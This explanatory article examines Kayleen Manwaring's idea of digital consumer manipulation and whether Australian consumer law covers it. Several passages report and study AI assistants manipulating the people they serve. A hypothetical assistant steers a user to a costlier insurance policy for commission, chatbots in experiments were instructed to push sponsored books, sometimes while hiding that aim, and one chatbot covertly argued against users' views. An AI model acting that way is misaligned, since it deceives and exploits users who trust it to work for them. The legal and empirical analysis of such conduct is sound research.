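# Kayleen Manwaring on digital consumer manipulation and whether consumer law can keep pace

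## What is digital consumer manipulation, and does it work?

Digital consumer manipulation is the use of personal data and behavioural research to exploit an individual buyer's biases, emotions or other weaknesses for profit. For example, a shop manipulates a customer in this sense if it knows what time of day he tends to give in and messages him then, whereas putting up a poster is just advertising.

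Kayleen Manwaring, a law academic at UNSW Sydney, coined the term "digital consumer manipulation". She writes on how consumer, privacy and insurance law deals with new technology, and still uses the term in the title of a 2026 article listed in UNSW's *Select Publications*. Her main statement of the problem is *Will Emerging Information Technologies Outpace Consumer Protection Law?*, published in 2018 in the Competition & Consumer Law Journal. In it, she examines whether Australia's existing consumer law would still protect people once everyday objects, from fridges to hairbrushes, could collect their data and deliver sales pitches to them. She made the same case that year in a conference paper, *Protecting consumers against manipulation in the context of emerging technologies*.

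### The law and the gap

The relevant law is the Australian Consumer Law, the national consumer protection statute set out in Schedule 2 to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. The national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), enforces it. The statute bans some specific sales tricks, such as bait advertising and pyramid schemes. It also broadly bans misleading conduct and unconscionable conduct, and courts can apply these two bans to practices that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed them. The statute's stated aims include preventing unfair practices and meeting the needs of vulnerable consumers, and Manwaring assesses manipulation against those aims.

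To do this, she uses the idea of regulatory disconnection, which she takes from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. It means a mismatch between a law written for earlier conditions and the activities that a new technology makes possible. She doesn't assume that new technology always produces one. Existing law already covers the theft of a driverless car, Manwaring writes in *Kickstarting Reconnection* (2017). But if the thief then crashes, it is much less clear whether the thief, the owner, the manufacturer or the developer of the faulty software should pay.

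She sorts such cases using a classification by Lyria Bennett Moses, another Australian scholar of law and technology. A new technology can make it unclear how a rule applies to new conduct. It can leave a rule too wide or too narrow. It can make a rule obsolete, because the conduct has died out, the facts that justified the rule have changed, or enforcement has become hopelessly difficult. Or it can bring a new harm that no rule addresses. Manwaring wants this sorting done early because of the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, regulators know too little about its harms, and by the time they know enough, the firms that profit from it are strong enough to resist regulation.

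### From markets to consumers

Most of the theory comes from Ryan Calo, an American law professor. His *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) builds on a 1999 argument by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar that if people are irrational in predictable ways, firms will learn to profit from it. The familiar example is the price of $9.99, which shoppers read as nearer to nine dollars than ten. Calo calls this "nudging for profit". Firms find it hard to abstain because they may lose business to competitors that exploit customers' biases.

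Calo added a focus on the individual. The $9.99 price works on everybody a little, but a firm that records its customers' behaviour and can reach them at any hour can look for one person's weakness and even trigger it. He cites a marketing study that claimed to find that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and advised companies to sell beauty products at these "prime vulnerability moments". He also imagines a dieter who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least able to resist. Both examples reappear, only slightly changed, in Manwaring's own story.

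Manwaring kept the theory but replaced "market" with "consumer" in its name for two reasons. "Market manipulation" is already an offence in Australian corporations law, where it concerns artificial prices for financial products. The word "market" also suggests that the conduct must distort a whole market, whereas she was interested in its effect on the person buying.

The concept's boundary is unclear, as its proponents admit. Calo himself asks how texting people at their most impulsive differs from putting chocolate beside the till. Mik (2016), in *The Erosion of Autonomy in Online Consumer Transactions*, has a fairly good answer. Every purchase happens under some outside influence, so the objection depends on whether the consumer can recognise the influence and neutralise it. Anyone can see the chocolate, but hardly anyone can tell why a text arrived when it did.

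### How it works, and what a hairbrush adds

Manwaring analyses only an enhanced form of digital consumer manipulation, in which the seller works through what she calls eObjects. *Surfing the third wave of computing* (Manwaring and Clarke, 2015) introduced the word for an object that is not by nature a computer, such as a hairbrush or a car, but contains a processor that collects, handles and communicates data. In the first wave of computing, many people shared one mainframe. In the second, each person had a desktop machine. In the third, many people live among many machines, most of which don't look like computers. Manwaring argues in her doctoral thesis that this third wave will substantially increase the opportunities for manipulation.

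The process begins with collecting data. An online shop records clicks and purchases, while a wristband, a glucose monitor or a smart speaker picks up what people do when they aren't shopping. Because a wristband or a brush usually has only one user, the seller also knows whose data it is.

Next the seller uses the data to make inferences about the consumer. Manwaring quotes the legal scholar Scott Peppet, who wrote that by 2014 analysts could use a phone's sensors to deduce its user's mood, stress, personality type, sleep patterns and the progress of Parkinson's disease. The seller can then use behavioural research to estimate which biases go with each state.

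The seller then chooses when and through which channel to reach the customer, and location matters most here. Shops began installing beacons, small low-power sensors that detect a phone coming through the door, after Apple released its version in 2013. A simple system sends everyone who enters the same voucher, while a more advanced one checks each customer's profile and might offer someone who likes shoes a discount on a pair in the aisle beside him.

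Finally, the object can also deliver the offer itself, as a message, a price change or a spoken suggestion. A human shop assistant meeting a new customer has none of this information. Being a machine isn't necessarily a disadvantage either, since some psychological research has found that people respond to a computer's flattery much as they do to a person's.

### Salil and Jessica

Manwaring illustrates this with a story about two neighbours in a new block of smart flats. She wrote it in 2018 and based it on products that were on sale or close to release.

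Salil is a nurse with type 1 diabetes and not much money. He wears a fitness band and a connected insulin pump, and he got his phone at a discount by agreeing to install the local shopping centre's app. One Saturday, he is tired and nearly ready to go home when he walks past a doughnut shop and gets a message on his phone that his favourites are on special. He buys them and feels a bit guilty, because he gave in to a similar message at about the same time last week.

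Manwaring analyses a scenario in which Jessica, who runs her own business, complains aloud about her wrinkles. Max, her digital assistant, picks up the remark but doesn't respond, and her hairbrush glows red to warn her of split ends. Business has been slow, so that evening she asks Max for videos on marketing to clients, and an advertisement for a beauty product plays before one of them. The next day, at Max's suggestion, she goes to the shopping centre. A billboard at the entrance shows a shabby woman who has lost her job, then uses a beauty product and becomes the glamorous head of her own consulting firm. As Jessica leaves, she gets an offer on her phone for a wrinkle cream at $150, down from $200, for one week only, and she buys it. In Manwaring's analysis, the microphone and hairbrush detect a possible weakness, the billboard reinforces it, and the time-limited discount pressures Jessica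 to buy. Manwaring calls the result a created vulnerability, one that the seller's own techniques have produced in an otherwise ordinary consumer.

In between, they have bought Mylin's birthday present. She wanted the exact toy and brand that her internet-connected doll had suggested.

At half past nine that night, Jessica is packing for a work trip when Max reminds her of her sister's birthday. She is horrified that her sister's favourite flowers cost about twice what she paid for them a fortnight earlier, but she orders them because she is out of time and her sister has been having trouble in her marriage. Manwaring supposes that the florist and Max's provider share this "exigency mark-up". Max then brings up Jessica's insurance renewal, which has risen by 10%. When she asks whether there is anything cheaper, Max replies that there is, but that this policy best suits her needs and preferences,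 and she approves the renewal.

The scenes require different things of the technology. The doughnut offer requires a location and a purchase history, while the flower offer requires an estimate of what Jessica will pay when she is in a hurry. The insurance offer requires little more than her trust in Max. Only the wrinkle cream offer depends on detecting her state of mind, which she had expressed aloud in the bathroom. These differences matter because the evidence is much better for some of the scenes than for others.

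Manwaring, drawing on Calo, Mik and others, names seven harms. Manipulation can erode consumers' autonomy, treat them unfairly, widen the gap between what sellers and consumers know, limit consumers' choice, distort competition, violate their privacy and compromise their dignity. Some of these harms don't depend on a sale. A firm that works out when a diabetic is least able to resist temptation has intruded on him even if he buys nothing. On choice, however, Manwaring claims that manipulation conflicts with the law's aims where it gets people to buy what they otherwise wouldn't have bought, and whether it does so is an empirical question.

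### Does profiling sell?

Manwaring based her claim that digital consumer manipulation works chiefly on *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), though she noted that the effectiveness of some behavioural marketing was still controversial. Matz and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes instead. From a database of users who had taken a personality test, they identified Likes typical of introverts, such as "Stargate", and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and aimed advertisements at people with those Likes.

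The largest campaign, for a British beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million women in a week. Introverts and extraverts saw advertisements written either for their own type or for the other. Women who saw a matching advertisement were no more likely to click, but they were 1.54 times as likely to buy.

People remember that figure, but very few of the women reached bought anything. The whole campaign produced 390 purchases. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought after a matching advertisement and about 10 after a mismatched one, so matching yielded one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 women reached. A technique can evidently be profitable for the seller even when it barely changes any one buyer's likelihood of buying. Here, advertisements for extraverts returned 410% on spending when extraverts saw them and 219% when introverts did.

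The other campaigns had smaller effects. A matching advertisement for a crossword app made people 1.31 times as likely to install it, though the gain came almost entirely from people who scored low on openness to new experience. For a puzzle game whose audience tended to be introverted, the researchers replaced the company's line "Ready? FIRE!" with one about winding down after a hard day, and the share of people reached who installed the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%.

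A more serious difficulty is that these audiences weren't assigned at random. Facebook's software decides which users within a target group see an advertisement, and it favours those it expects to respond. *The A-B Test Deception*, a marketing paper on such tests, explains that each advertisement therefore goes to its own optimised mix of users, so the groups may differ before they see the advertisements. Dean Eckles and colleagues made this criticism of the 2017 study. In the crossword campaign the four groups ranged from 8,926 people to 29,277, which is consistent with the criticism but doesn't prove it. Matz and her co-authors, in their *Reply to Eckles et al*, agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general but thought it unlikely that they explained this pattern of results. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), researchers were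 still telling advertisers that platform tests of this kind don't support causal conclusions the way a randomised experiment does.

The wider literature gives the idea even less support. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, pooled 41 studies and found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality. This is a correlation of a little over 0.2, so a seller will send many of the tailored messages to the wrong people. The messages had negligible effects on behaviour. Once Perla and colleagues allowed for flaws in study design, the effect of the whole process, from data to changed behaviour, was close to zero.

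This should weaken confidence in the personality version of Manwaring's premise. It barely affects the rest of her account, because personality is only one of the things a seller might infer, and a doughnut offer timed to a tired man's Saturday afternoon doesn't rely on it. She could also say that a glucose monitor yields better data than a Facebook Like. That may be true, but it is a prediction that none of these studies tests.

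Language models have made tailored messages nearly free to write, which revived hopes for the technique. Across four studies with 1,788 people, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages personalised by ChatGPT were more influential than messages without personalisation. Later results are less encouraging. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written political arguments changed attitudes, but that tailoring them to the reader added little to a single generic message. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose between advertisements written by AI and by human experts. When both were written for a given personality type, people chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When both used general appeals, such as authority or popularity, people chose the AI's 59.1%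 of the time. The AI's advantage seems to come more from writing good advertisements than from tailoring them to the reader.

### Does the assistant sell?

The evidence is different for software that can hold a conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Manwaring's story. In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a shopper choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

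| What the shopper met | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Moving the shop into a chat window made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the rate. Adding labels lowered the rate only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who used the persuasive chatbot without labels, 22.3% said they had noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% when the chatbot hid its purpose.

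The tactics most closely associated with the models' success were casting doubt on the other books and describing them flatly, followed by personalisation. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics. Fabrication was rare, but embellishment was common. Max's answer about the insurance, that cheaper policies exist but this one suits Jessica best, is an example of the leading tactic that Manwaring wrote eight years earlier.

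The 61% figure may not apply directly to real shopping. The book cost the participants nothing, and when the researchers offered a dollar in its place, roughly two-thirds took the dollar, whichever version they had used. People who care that little about a choice are easy to steer. Salvi and colleagues instead conclude that the chatbot convinced the shoppers it persuaded, because they kept their books as often as the rest did. Both readings may be right. After learning what had happened, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups gave up a book they had meant to keep, compared with hardly anyone in the search group. The experiment probably understates the danger in one respect, because it promoted books at random, whereas a real seller would promote the ones each customer was most likely to accept.

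Persuasion by chatbot also works when people's own money is at stake. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. They attribute the advantage to AI producing a lot of information quickly. This explanation doesn't much resemble Manwaring's, because it doesn't require a hidden weakness in the listener. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length.

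The best evidence against the effectiveness of covert influence comes from outside commerce. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

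The experiment measured political views, not purchases, and the difference probably matters. People usually already have opinions on economic policy and seldom raise the subject with a chatbot. A shopper often has no firm preference and asks for a recommendation, starting the persuasive conversation without any prompting from the seller. That would make Jessica's exchange with Max closer to the open conversation than to the stealthy one, even though she doesn't know who is paying for the advice. It is harder to guess whether the effect would last over months with the same assistant. Salvi and colleagues observed a single shopping session, and they think repetition could build either trust or suspicion.

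## Does the ban on misleading conduct reach it?

The ban on misleading conduct covers manipulation that gives the buyer a false belief about a fact, such as what a product costs or does. Manwaring argues that it does not cover manipulation that works in other ways, and that it is poorly suited to cases where the seller has undermined the buyer's ability to be careful. Later court decisions mostly support the first argument and weaken the second.

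### What the two sections require

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. Section 29 prohibits false or misleading representations about a fixed list of subjects, including price, quality and performance. In *Self Care v Allergan* (2023), the High Court of Australia set out four steps for applying section 18. A court identifies the conduct, checks that it took place in trade or commerce, works out what it conveyed to its audience, and decides whether conduct with that meaning tends to lead people into error.

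A regulator has to prove only that the conduct was likely to mislead, not that it deceived anyone. "Likely" means a real chance, which can be below 50%. A company can breach section 18 by misstating a fact it believed to be true, or by making a literally true statement that leaves a false impression.

A breach of section 29 can be criminal as well as civil, but the section is narrower than section 18. It requires a representation, meaning a stated or implied claim of fact, and the representation must fit the list. Section 18 requires only conduct. This difference matters for manipulation because a well-timed message or a personal price may not state anything false. Such conduct can fall only under section 18, and only if it leads someone into error.

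### Errors of fact and errors of judgement

The first gap Manwaring identifies concerns the word "error". In *Protecting consumers against manipulation in the context of emerging technologies*, she borrows the American legal scholar Richard Craswell's 1985 distinction between three ways advertising works. It can change what people believe about a product, for example that it is cheaper than its rivals. It can change how they decide, for example by setting a one-week deadline that stops them comparing prices. Or it can make them like a brand without knowing why, because they have often seen it beside something attractive.

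A false belief of the first sort is a factual error. Craswell described the other effects as errors of evaluation, "if they can be called that", and Manwaring calls them normative errors. If the advertising convinces Jessica that she must hide her wrinkles to succeed in business, it has distorted her judgement without misinforming her about the cream.

Courts have sometimes found misleading conduct where nobody made a strictly false statement. Manwaring finds a factual error in each of these cases, so they do not show that section 18 covers normative errors. A customer misled by silence believes that the seller has disclosed everything important. A customer misled by an opinion or a prediction believes that the speaker had reasonable grounds for it. When a business uses a famous character's image without permission, the public believes that the owner agreed.

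The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Whether hiding wrinkles helps a consultant to win clients is partly a question of fact, and a promise of new clients on a billboard would be a claim about the cream's benefits, which section 29 covers. Jessica's billboard probably falls outside the section because few people would read its story as a promise. But Manwaring is right about how courts approach such advertising. The serum in *Self Care* carried the phrase "instant Botox alternative". A lower court thought buyers would take this to mean that the effect would last as long as that of Botox, which can work for four months, whereas the serum's effect was noticeable for eight hours at most. The High Court disagreed and found nothing misleading in the phrase, as Bar News' *PROTOX vs BOTOX* (2023) reports. The argument was about how long the product worked, and whether the advertising played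 on a fear of ageing had no bearing on it.

The same focus on information shaped the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2022). Google had asked account holders to let it combine their personal information with their activity on other companies' websites and apps, and to use the result for advertising. The ACCC alleged that the notice didn't adequately tell people what they were agreeing to, but it lost. It also argued that Google had designed the notice to get as many people as possible to click "I AGREE", whether or not they understood it. Such a design is close to what Manwaring means by manipulation, but the judge observed that the ACCC had not included this claim in its formal allegations. He quoted an earlier description of error as a wrong conclusion "about some fact or matter". The words "or matter" might cover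 more than facts, but Manwaring found no judgment that had gone that far.

### The price of the flowers

Whether personalised pricing is misleading can depend on one sentence. Suppose Jessica paid $50 for the flowers a fortnight ago, and her digital assistant, Max, now quotes her $100 because its provider's software has detected that she is in a hurry.

If Max only quotes the price, Manwaring thinks neither section applies. Jessica knows what the flowers cost, and nothing has led her to think everyone pays the same. Buyers haggle at markets and car dealerships, and supermarkets charge different prices in different places.

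If Max says that $100 is the lowest price available while another florist is selling the same flowers for $60, it has made a false representation about price, and both sections are likely to apply. The same is true if it says high demand caused an increase that the software made because Jessica was in a hurry. The ACCC took a similar position in its 2016 guidance for platforms such as Uber. It did not object to surge pricing itself, but it warned platforms not to claim that they were cheaper than competitors when their algorithms sometimes made this untrue, and not to raise prices for other reasons after telling customers that prices followed demand.

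So Jessica loses the same $50 either way, and the seller's safest course is to explain nothing.

### The reasonable consumer

The second gap is about whom the conduct must mislead. In 1979 a court would protect people of somewhat less than average intelligence, and excluded only the "quite unusually stupid". In *Puxu* (1982), Chief Justice Gibbs was stricter. He held that the test was the effect on reasonable members of the audience, because Parliament could not have meant to burden businesses to protect people who fail to take reasonable care of their own interests. In *Campomar* (2000), the High Court referred to "ordinary" or "reasonable" members and let judges disregard "extreme or fanciful" reactions.

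*Butcher* (2004) applies to individuals who sue for their own losses. They must show that the conduct caused the loss, and the court considers what each side knew about the other. A judge could therefore take account of everything that Max's provider had learned about Jessica, which may help her, but must still ask how a reasonable person in her position, knowing what she knew, would have understood the seller's behaviour.

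Manwaring objects that this test assumes that consumers have the capacity that manipulation undermines. Salil, the diabetic nurse, might ignore a doughnut offer when he is rested, so the seller waits until he is tired. A court that asks how a careful shopper would have reacted is judging him by the state of mind that the seller made sure to avoid. Created vulnerability is a serious problem for the law because a more effective technique makes its target behave less like the person whom the test protects.

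The objection is good, but it matters less than the first, because a more forgiving standard of reasonableness only helps people who have come to believe something false. Even if a court judged the doughnut offer by its effect on a tired diabetic, Salil would still have no claim under section 18, because he knew what the doughnuts were and what they cost.

### Trivago and Google

Since 2018, courts have also treated the reasonable consumer much more like a real person. The most important case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, displayed one offer for each hotel in large green type and others beside it in smaller grey type. Its television advertisements promised to help people find their ideal hotel "for the best price". But booking sites paid Trivago for every click, and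 the size of the payment strongly influenced which offer its algorithm put in green.

In 66.8% of listings, there was a cheaper offer than the green one. The difference was often small, and in 88.7% of all listings the green offer was within 10% of the cheapest. But when the green offer wasn't the cheapest, the payment explained the choice more than any other factor.

The trial judge accepted expert evidence that most people choosing a hotel take the first option that is good enough instead of weighing every one, and that a higher price shown next to an offer makes it look like a bargain. Three appeal judges agreed that such people were unlikely to attach much significance to a cheaper offer in grey, and that ordinary, reasonable users would think the green one was the cheapest or otherwise the best. They also dismissed Trivago's explanation, which appeared only when a user's cursor hovered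 over the right spot and referred vaguely to "compensation". The case ended in a penalty of $44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

This partly answers Manwaring's second objection, because the judges didn't require the reasonable consumer to be free of bias. But nearly everybody has the biases at issue in *Trivago*. A weakness particular to one person is harder to fit into the test, though it may be possible. In *Self Care* the High Court said that an audience may be defined by a common attribute, habit or interest, and that its ordinary members can react in a range of reasonable ways. If a seller aims a message only at tired diabetics, a court could arguably treat them as the audience.

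*Trivago* doesn't close the first gap, because bias mattered only because it explained why people believed something false. Trivago also showed a higher, crossed-out price in red above many of its green offers. This broke the law because the red price was sometimes for a different category of room. An honest comparison would have exploited the same bias lawfully. By the same reasoning, Jessica has no complaint about the discount on her wrinkle cream if the cream really sold for $200 before.

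The ACCC partly succeeded in a separate case from the one about the consent notice, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2021). Google had led some Android users to think that "Location History" was the only account setting that determined whether it kept identifiable data about where they were, when a second setting, "Web & App Activity", also let it do so. The NZ Herald reported that the judge said this would not have misled all reasonable users, but that it misled or was likely to mislead some of them. He too relied on behavioural evidence, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *Key learnings from ACCC v Google (No 2) for disclosing data practices* explains. The penalty was $60 million, according to the ACCC's *Google LLC to pay $60 million for misleading representations*.

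Katharine Kemp, a law academic at UNSW, pointed out on the media law blog Inforrm (2021) that the court didn't consider whether collecting the data was legitimate or proportionate. It didn't need to under this ban, because Google's fault lay in what its screens led people to believe.

Privacy law can apply to unfair practices that may not mislead anyone. In 2026, Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against the operator of 2Apply, an online form for rental applications. The ruling dealt partly with online choice architecture, the design of the screens and settings within which people make choices. The form warned applicants that leaving out information might affect whether they were considered suitable tenants, and required them to accept direct marketing to apply. Mallesons' *Dark patterns in focus* (2026) reports that the commissioner found the collection of data unfair even though the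 form's statements were "not necessarily untrue or misleading". The operator has applied for a review, so the ruling may not stand, but it is an example of a regulator condemning pressure without identifying a false belief.

### Is the assistant's advice a statement of fact?

Max told Jessica that the more expensive insurance policy suited her best. A seller might defend this as mere opinion. Trivago made a similar argument, that its green offers were only recommendations. The judges rejected it because people who use a search engine know that no human chooses the results, and they expect an objective assessment of the offers.

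Max's answer is, if anything, easier to judge than the green type, because it makes the claim in words. On the reasoning in *Trivago*, Max has told Jessica that this policy came first in a comparison of policies against her needs. That is false if the insurer's commission determined the choice. Even if a court treated the answer as an opinion, Max's provider would need reasonable grounds for it. Equivalent bans in the financial services statute would cover the claim, because insurance is a financial service. Existing law therefore handles this scene better than the others, and this scene also needs the least sophisticated technology.

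The provider's best reply may be that everyone knows such assistants earn commissions. Courts have reached different conclusions about what consumers assume. In *Trivago*, the judges thought a consumer would never guess that payments affected the ranking. In the location case, the ACCC argued that users would think Google collected the data for their benefit rather than its own. The court dismissed this argument because, the Australian Times reported, reasonable users would have assumed that Google was getting as much commercial advantage as it could. An assistant that people treat as their own helper seems closer to *Trivago*, but this could change as they learn how such services make money. A commission that everyone knew about would be harder to call misleading, even if it distorted the advice just as much.

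Proof would also be harder. In *Trivago*, experts could analyse the ranking data, and they agreed that price was the only feature of the offer the algorithm took into account. A chatbot that follows an instruction to favour a sponsor has no such formula, although the instruction itself would be strong evidence. A chatbot can also favour a sponsor without lying. The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested rarely invented anything, but they cast doubt on rival books and described them flatly. Australian courts accept that a half-truth can mislead, so one-sided doubts might breach section 18, but it is difficult to see what false belief a flat description creates.

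### The European debate

European law uses a similar standard, the "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the European Union's main law on sales practices, makes an exception for practices that target an identifiable group whose age, infirmity or credulity makes its members especially vulnerable. A court then considers the practice's effect on the average member of that group.

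Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that this division between average and vulnerable people does not hold online. Sellers can profile anyone's weaknesses and adjust the setting in which that person chooses, so most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable. This goes further than Manwaring's idea of created vulnerability, which drew on Helberger's earlier work.

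Other scholars worry that if everyone online is vulnerable, the concept is too broad to help a court decide which practices are unfair. Helberger and colleagues also cite a more modest view from the European Commission, which in 2016 described vulnerability as situational, meaning that a person can be vulnerable in one situation and not in another. This view fits Salil well and, unlike the universal one, gives a court something to look for, namely whether the seller reached him when he was less able to resist.

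The directive offers a way around Manwaring's first gap. Trzaskowski (2024) explains in *Manipulation by Design* that it prohibits not only misleading practices but also aggressive ones, and those that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Neither of these further bans requires a false belief. But a court must decide how much distortion is enough, and the directive makes no reference to the seller's intent. This could seriously hinder a case against personalised advertising, which may hardly change the average consumer's behaviour, as in the Facebook campaigns by Matz and colleagues.

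## Does the ban on unconscionable conduct fill the gap?

Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law also prohibits unconscionable conduct in connection with selling goods or services, roughly meaning business conduct that offends conscience. This ban can apply even when the consumer holds no false belief. Manwaring concludes in *Protecting consumers against manipulation in the context of emerging technologies* that it probably covers the worst digital manipulation, but that nobody can say in advance where its limits are. Courts have since strengthened the case that it covers such manipulation, but they haven't made its limits much clearer.

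### What makes conduct unconscionable

The word "unconscionable" comes from an older doctrine that judges developed. Paterson and Ryan (2013), in *Casino Not Liable for Bets Made by Problem Gambler*, quote the test from the High Court's decision in *Amadio* (1983): a court will undo a transaction if one party was at a "special disadvantage" and the other took unfair advantage of it. The disadvantage has to be personal, like old age or illness, and the stronger party has to know about it. Being tired on a Saturday afternoon probably doesn't count, and Jessica has no special disadvantage until the seller creates one.

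Section 20 turns that doctrine into a statutory ban. Section 21 sets a broader standard, which lawyers call statutory unconscionability. Parliament stated in the section that the older doctrine does not limit it. Under section 21(4)(b), the ban can also apply to "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" even if nobody identifies a person it disadvantaged.

Section 22 lists matters for courts to consider, though they can consider others. The list includes each side's bargaining power, undue pressure and unfair tactics, the price of the same thing elsewhere, whether the seller treated similar customers consistently, any unreasonable failure to disclose conduct that might affect the buyer's interests, and good faith.

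None of these requires a false belief, and some fit manipulation closely. If a florist doubles the price because software has detected that a customer is in a hurry, the florist is treating her differently from other customers and charging more than the flowers cost elsewhere. *Future-Proof Doctrine or Relic of an Equitable Past* (Chan, 2022) reports that the ACCC warned businesses during the pandemic that excessive prices could be unconscionable. Still, birthday flowers aren't a necessity, and a court might well decide that Jessica simply paid too much.

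### Accurate offers to people likely to accept them

The best precedent for Manwaring's argument is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities & Investments Commission v National Exchange Pty Ltd* (2005). National Exchange sent unsolicited offers to buy shares in Aevum, a company that had once belonged to its members. The price was well below market value, but the back of the offer document gave an accurate estimate of what the shares were worth. The court found nothing misleading in it.

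The court still found the conduct unconscionable. The man who controlled National Exchange admitted that he targeted members of such companies because he thought them more likely to accept less than fair value. In the passage Manwaring quotes, the judges called the shareholders inexperienced people "who would act irrationally from a purely commercial viewpoint". So a seller can tell the truth and still break the law by choosing people for their predicted irrationality. A firm that uses data to choose one person and one moment is acting at least as deliberately as National Exchange, which chose a whole group on a hunch and offered them all the same deal.

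Manwaring also relies on Jeannie Paterson and Gerard Brody's work on predatory business models, which depend on customers who are poorly placed to protect themselves. Their examples include payday loans, funeral insurance and unsuitable courses sold to people on social security. They concluded that Australian courts had generally applied the ban successfully to such businesses.

Manwaring then suggests that digital manipulation may be worse, because a manipulative seller sets out to create the weakness it exploits, while a payday lender exploits one it finds. This distinction is appealing, but a court may not give it much weight, because much ordinary advertising tries to make people feel that they lack something. It also fits only some of her scenes. The billboard may have made Jessica anxious about her wrinkles, but the doughnut shop didn't make Salil tired or diabetic. The deliberate selection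 in *National Exchange* seems a firmer basis for a case.

Her own candidates for unconscionable conduct are the doll and the doughnuts. The doll disguises marketing as conversation with a nine-year-old who is emotionally attached to it. The doughnut offer may qualify if the marketer's algorithm uses research on how tiredness, blood sugar and time of day affect willpower, and the marketer knows that Salil has diabetes. That condition matters because a shop could send the same offer using only his location and past purchases, which is much harder to call predatory.

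### An attempt may be enough

Under section 21(4)(b), a regulator doesn't have to identify anyone whom the conduct disadvantaged, so Manwaring argues that an unsuccessful attempt to exploit consumers may be enough for a breach. If so, a seller couldn't defend itself by showing that its technique doesn't work.

Under section 21, a regulator might not need to identify which buyers the targeting swayed. This matters a lot because the measured effects of targeting are so small. In the beauty campaign that Matz and colleagues ran on Facebook, nobody could say which buyers would not have bought without the targeting.

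The regulator would still have to prove that there was a system, and personalisation makes this harder. Chan explains that in a 2018 case against Unique International College, evidence about six of about 3,600 students was not enough to prove a system, because nothing showed that the six were typical. The judges observed that such individual accounts prove more when the conduct is generic and depends less on who the consumer is. Personalised selling depends heavily on who the consumer is, and each customer may get a different message at a different time. A regulator would probably need the seller's code, instructions or internal emails, since few sellers will be as frank as the man behind National Exchange.

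### Reasons for doubt

The standard was unsettled when Manwaring wrote. Some judges required a "high level of moral obloquy", meaning disgraceful behaviour, while others asked whether the conduct fell short of accepted community standards. Under either approach, unfairness or a seller's greater bargaining power is unlikely to be enough on its own.

Manwaring also notes that the successful cases on pressure generally involved salespeople dealing with customers in person, and often conduct that broke or probably broke another rule, such as the rules on door-to-door selling. She wasn't sure a judge would think a text message, a digital assistant or a doll could exert the same pressure. The chatbot experiment by Salvi and colleagues would now give a regulator better evidence on this point than she had.

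The most discouraging precedent is the High Court of Australia's *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013). Harry Kakavas, a diagnosed pathological gambler, lost $20.5 million at a Melbourne casino and sued unsuccessfully to recover it. The judges doubted that he had a special disadvantage, because they thought he could still make rational decisions, including whether to exclude himself from the casino. According to Paterson and Ryan, they also found that the casino did not actually know of any such disadvantage. Manwaring takes the case as a sign that judges tend to assume people can look after themselves, even when their psychology makes this difficult.

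She gives two reasons why it may not matter much for digital manipulation. The judges decided it under the older doctrine, not under section 21, and they stressed that gambling is unusual because each side openly tries to take the other's money. The second reason applies strongly to Max, since Jessica thinks her assistant is working for her. The casino's lack of knowledge may be another difference. A seller that has profiled a customer's weaknesses will find it harder to deny knowing about them, although the information may exist only in software that no employee has looked at.

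### Why vagueness costs more when technology moves fast

Parliament has repeatedly refused to define "unconscionable" or to add examples to the statute. Governments have instead recommended test cases and guidance from the ACCC. In its 2012 guide for businesses, the ACCC began its explanation by warning that unconscionable conduct "can be a difficult concept to understand". Judges have defended the vagueness. In a 2015 case about bank fees, Chief Justice Allsop wrote that an "agonised search for definition" would end in disappointment.

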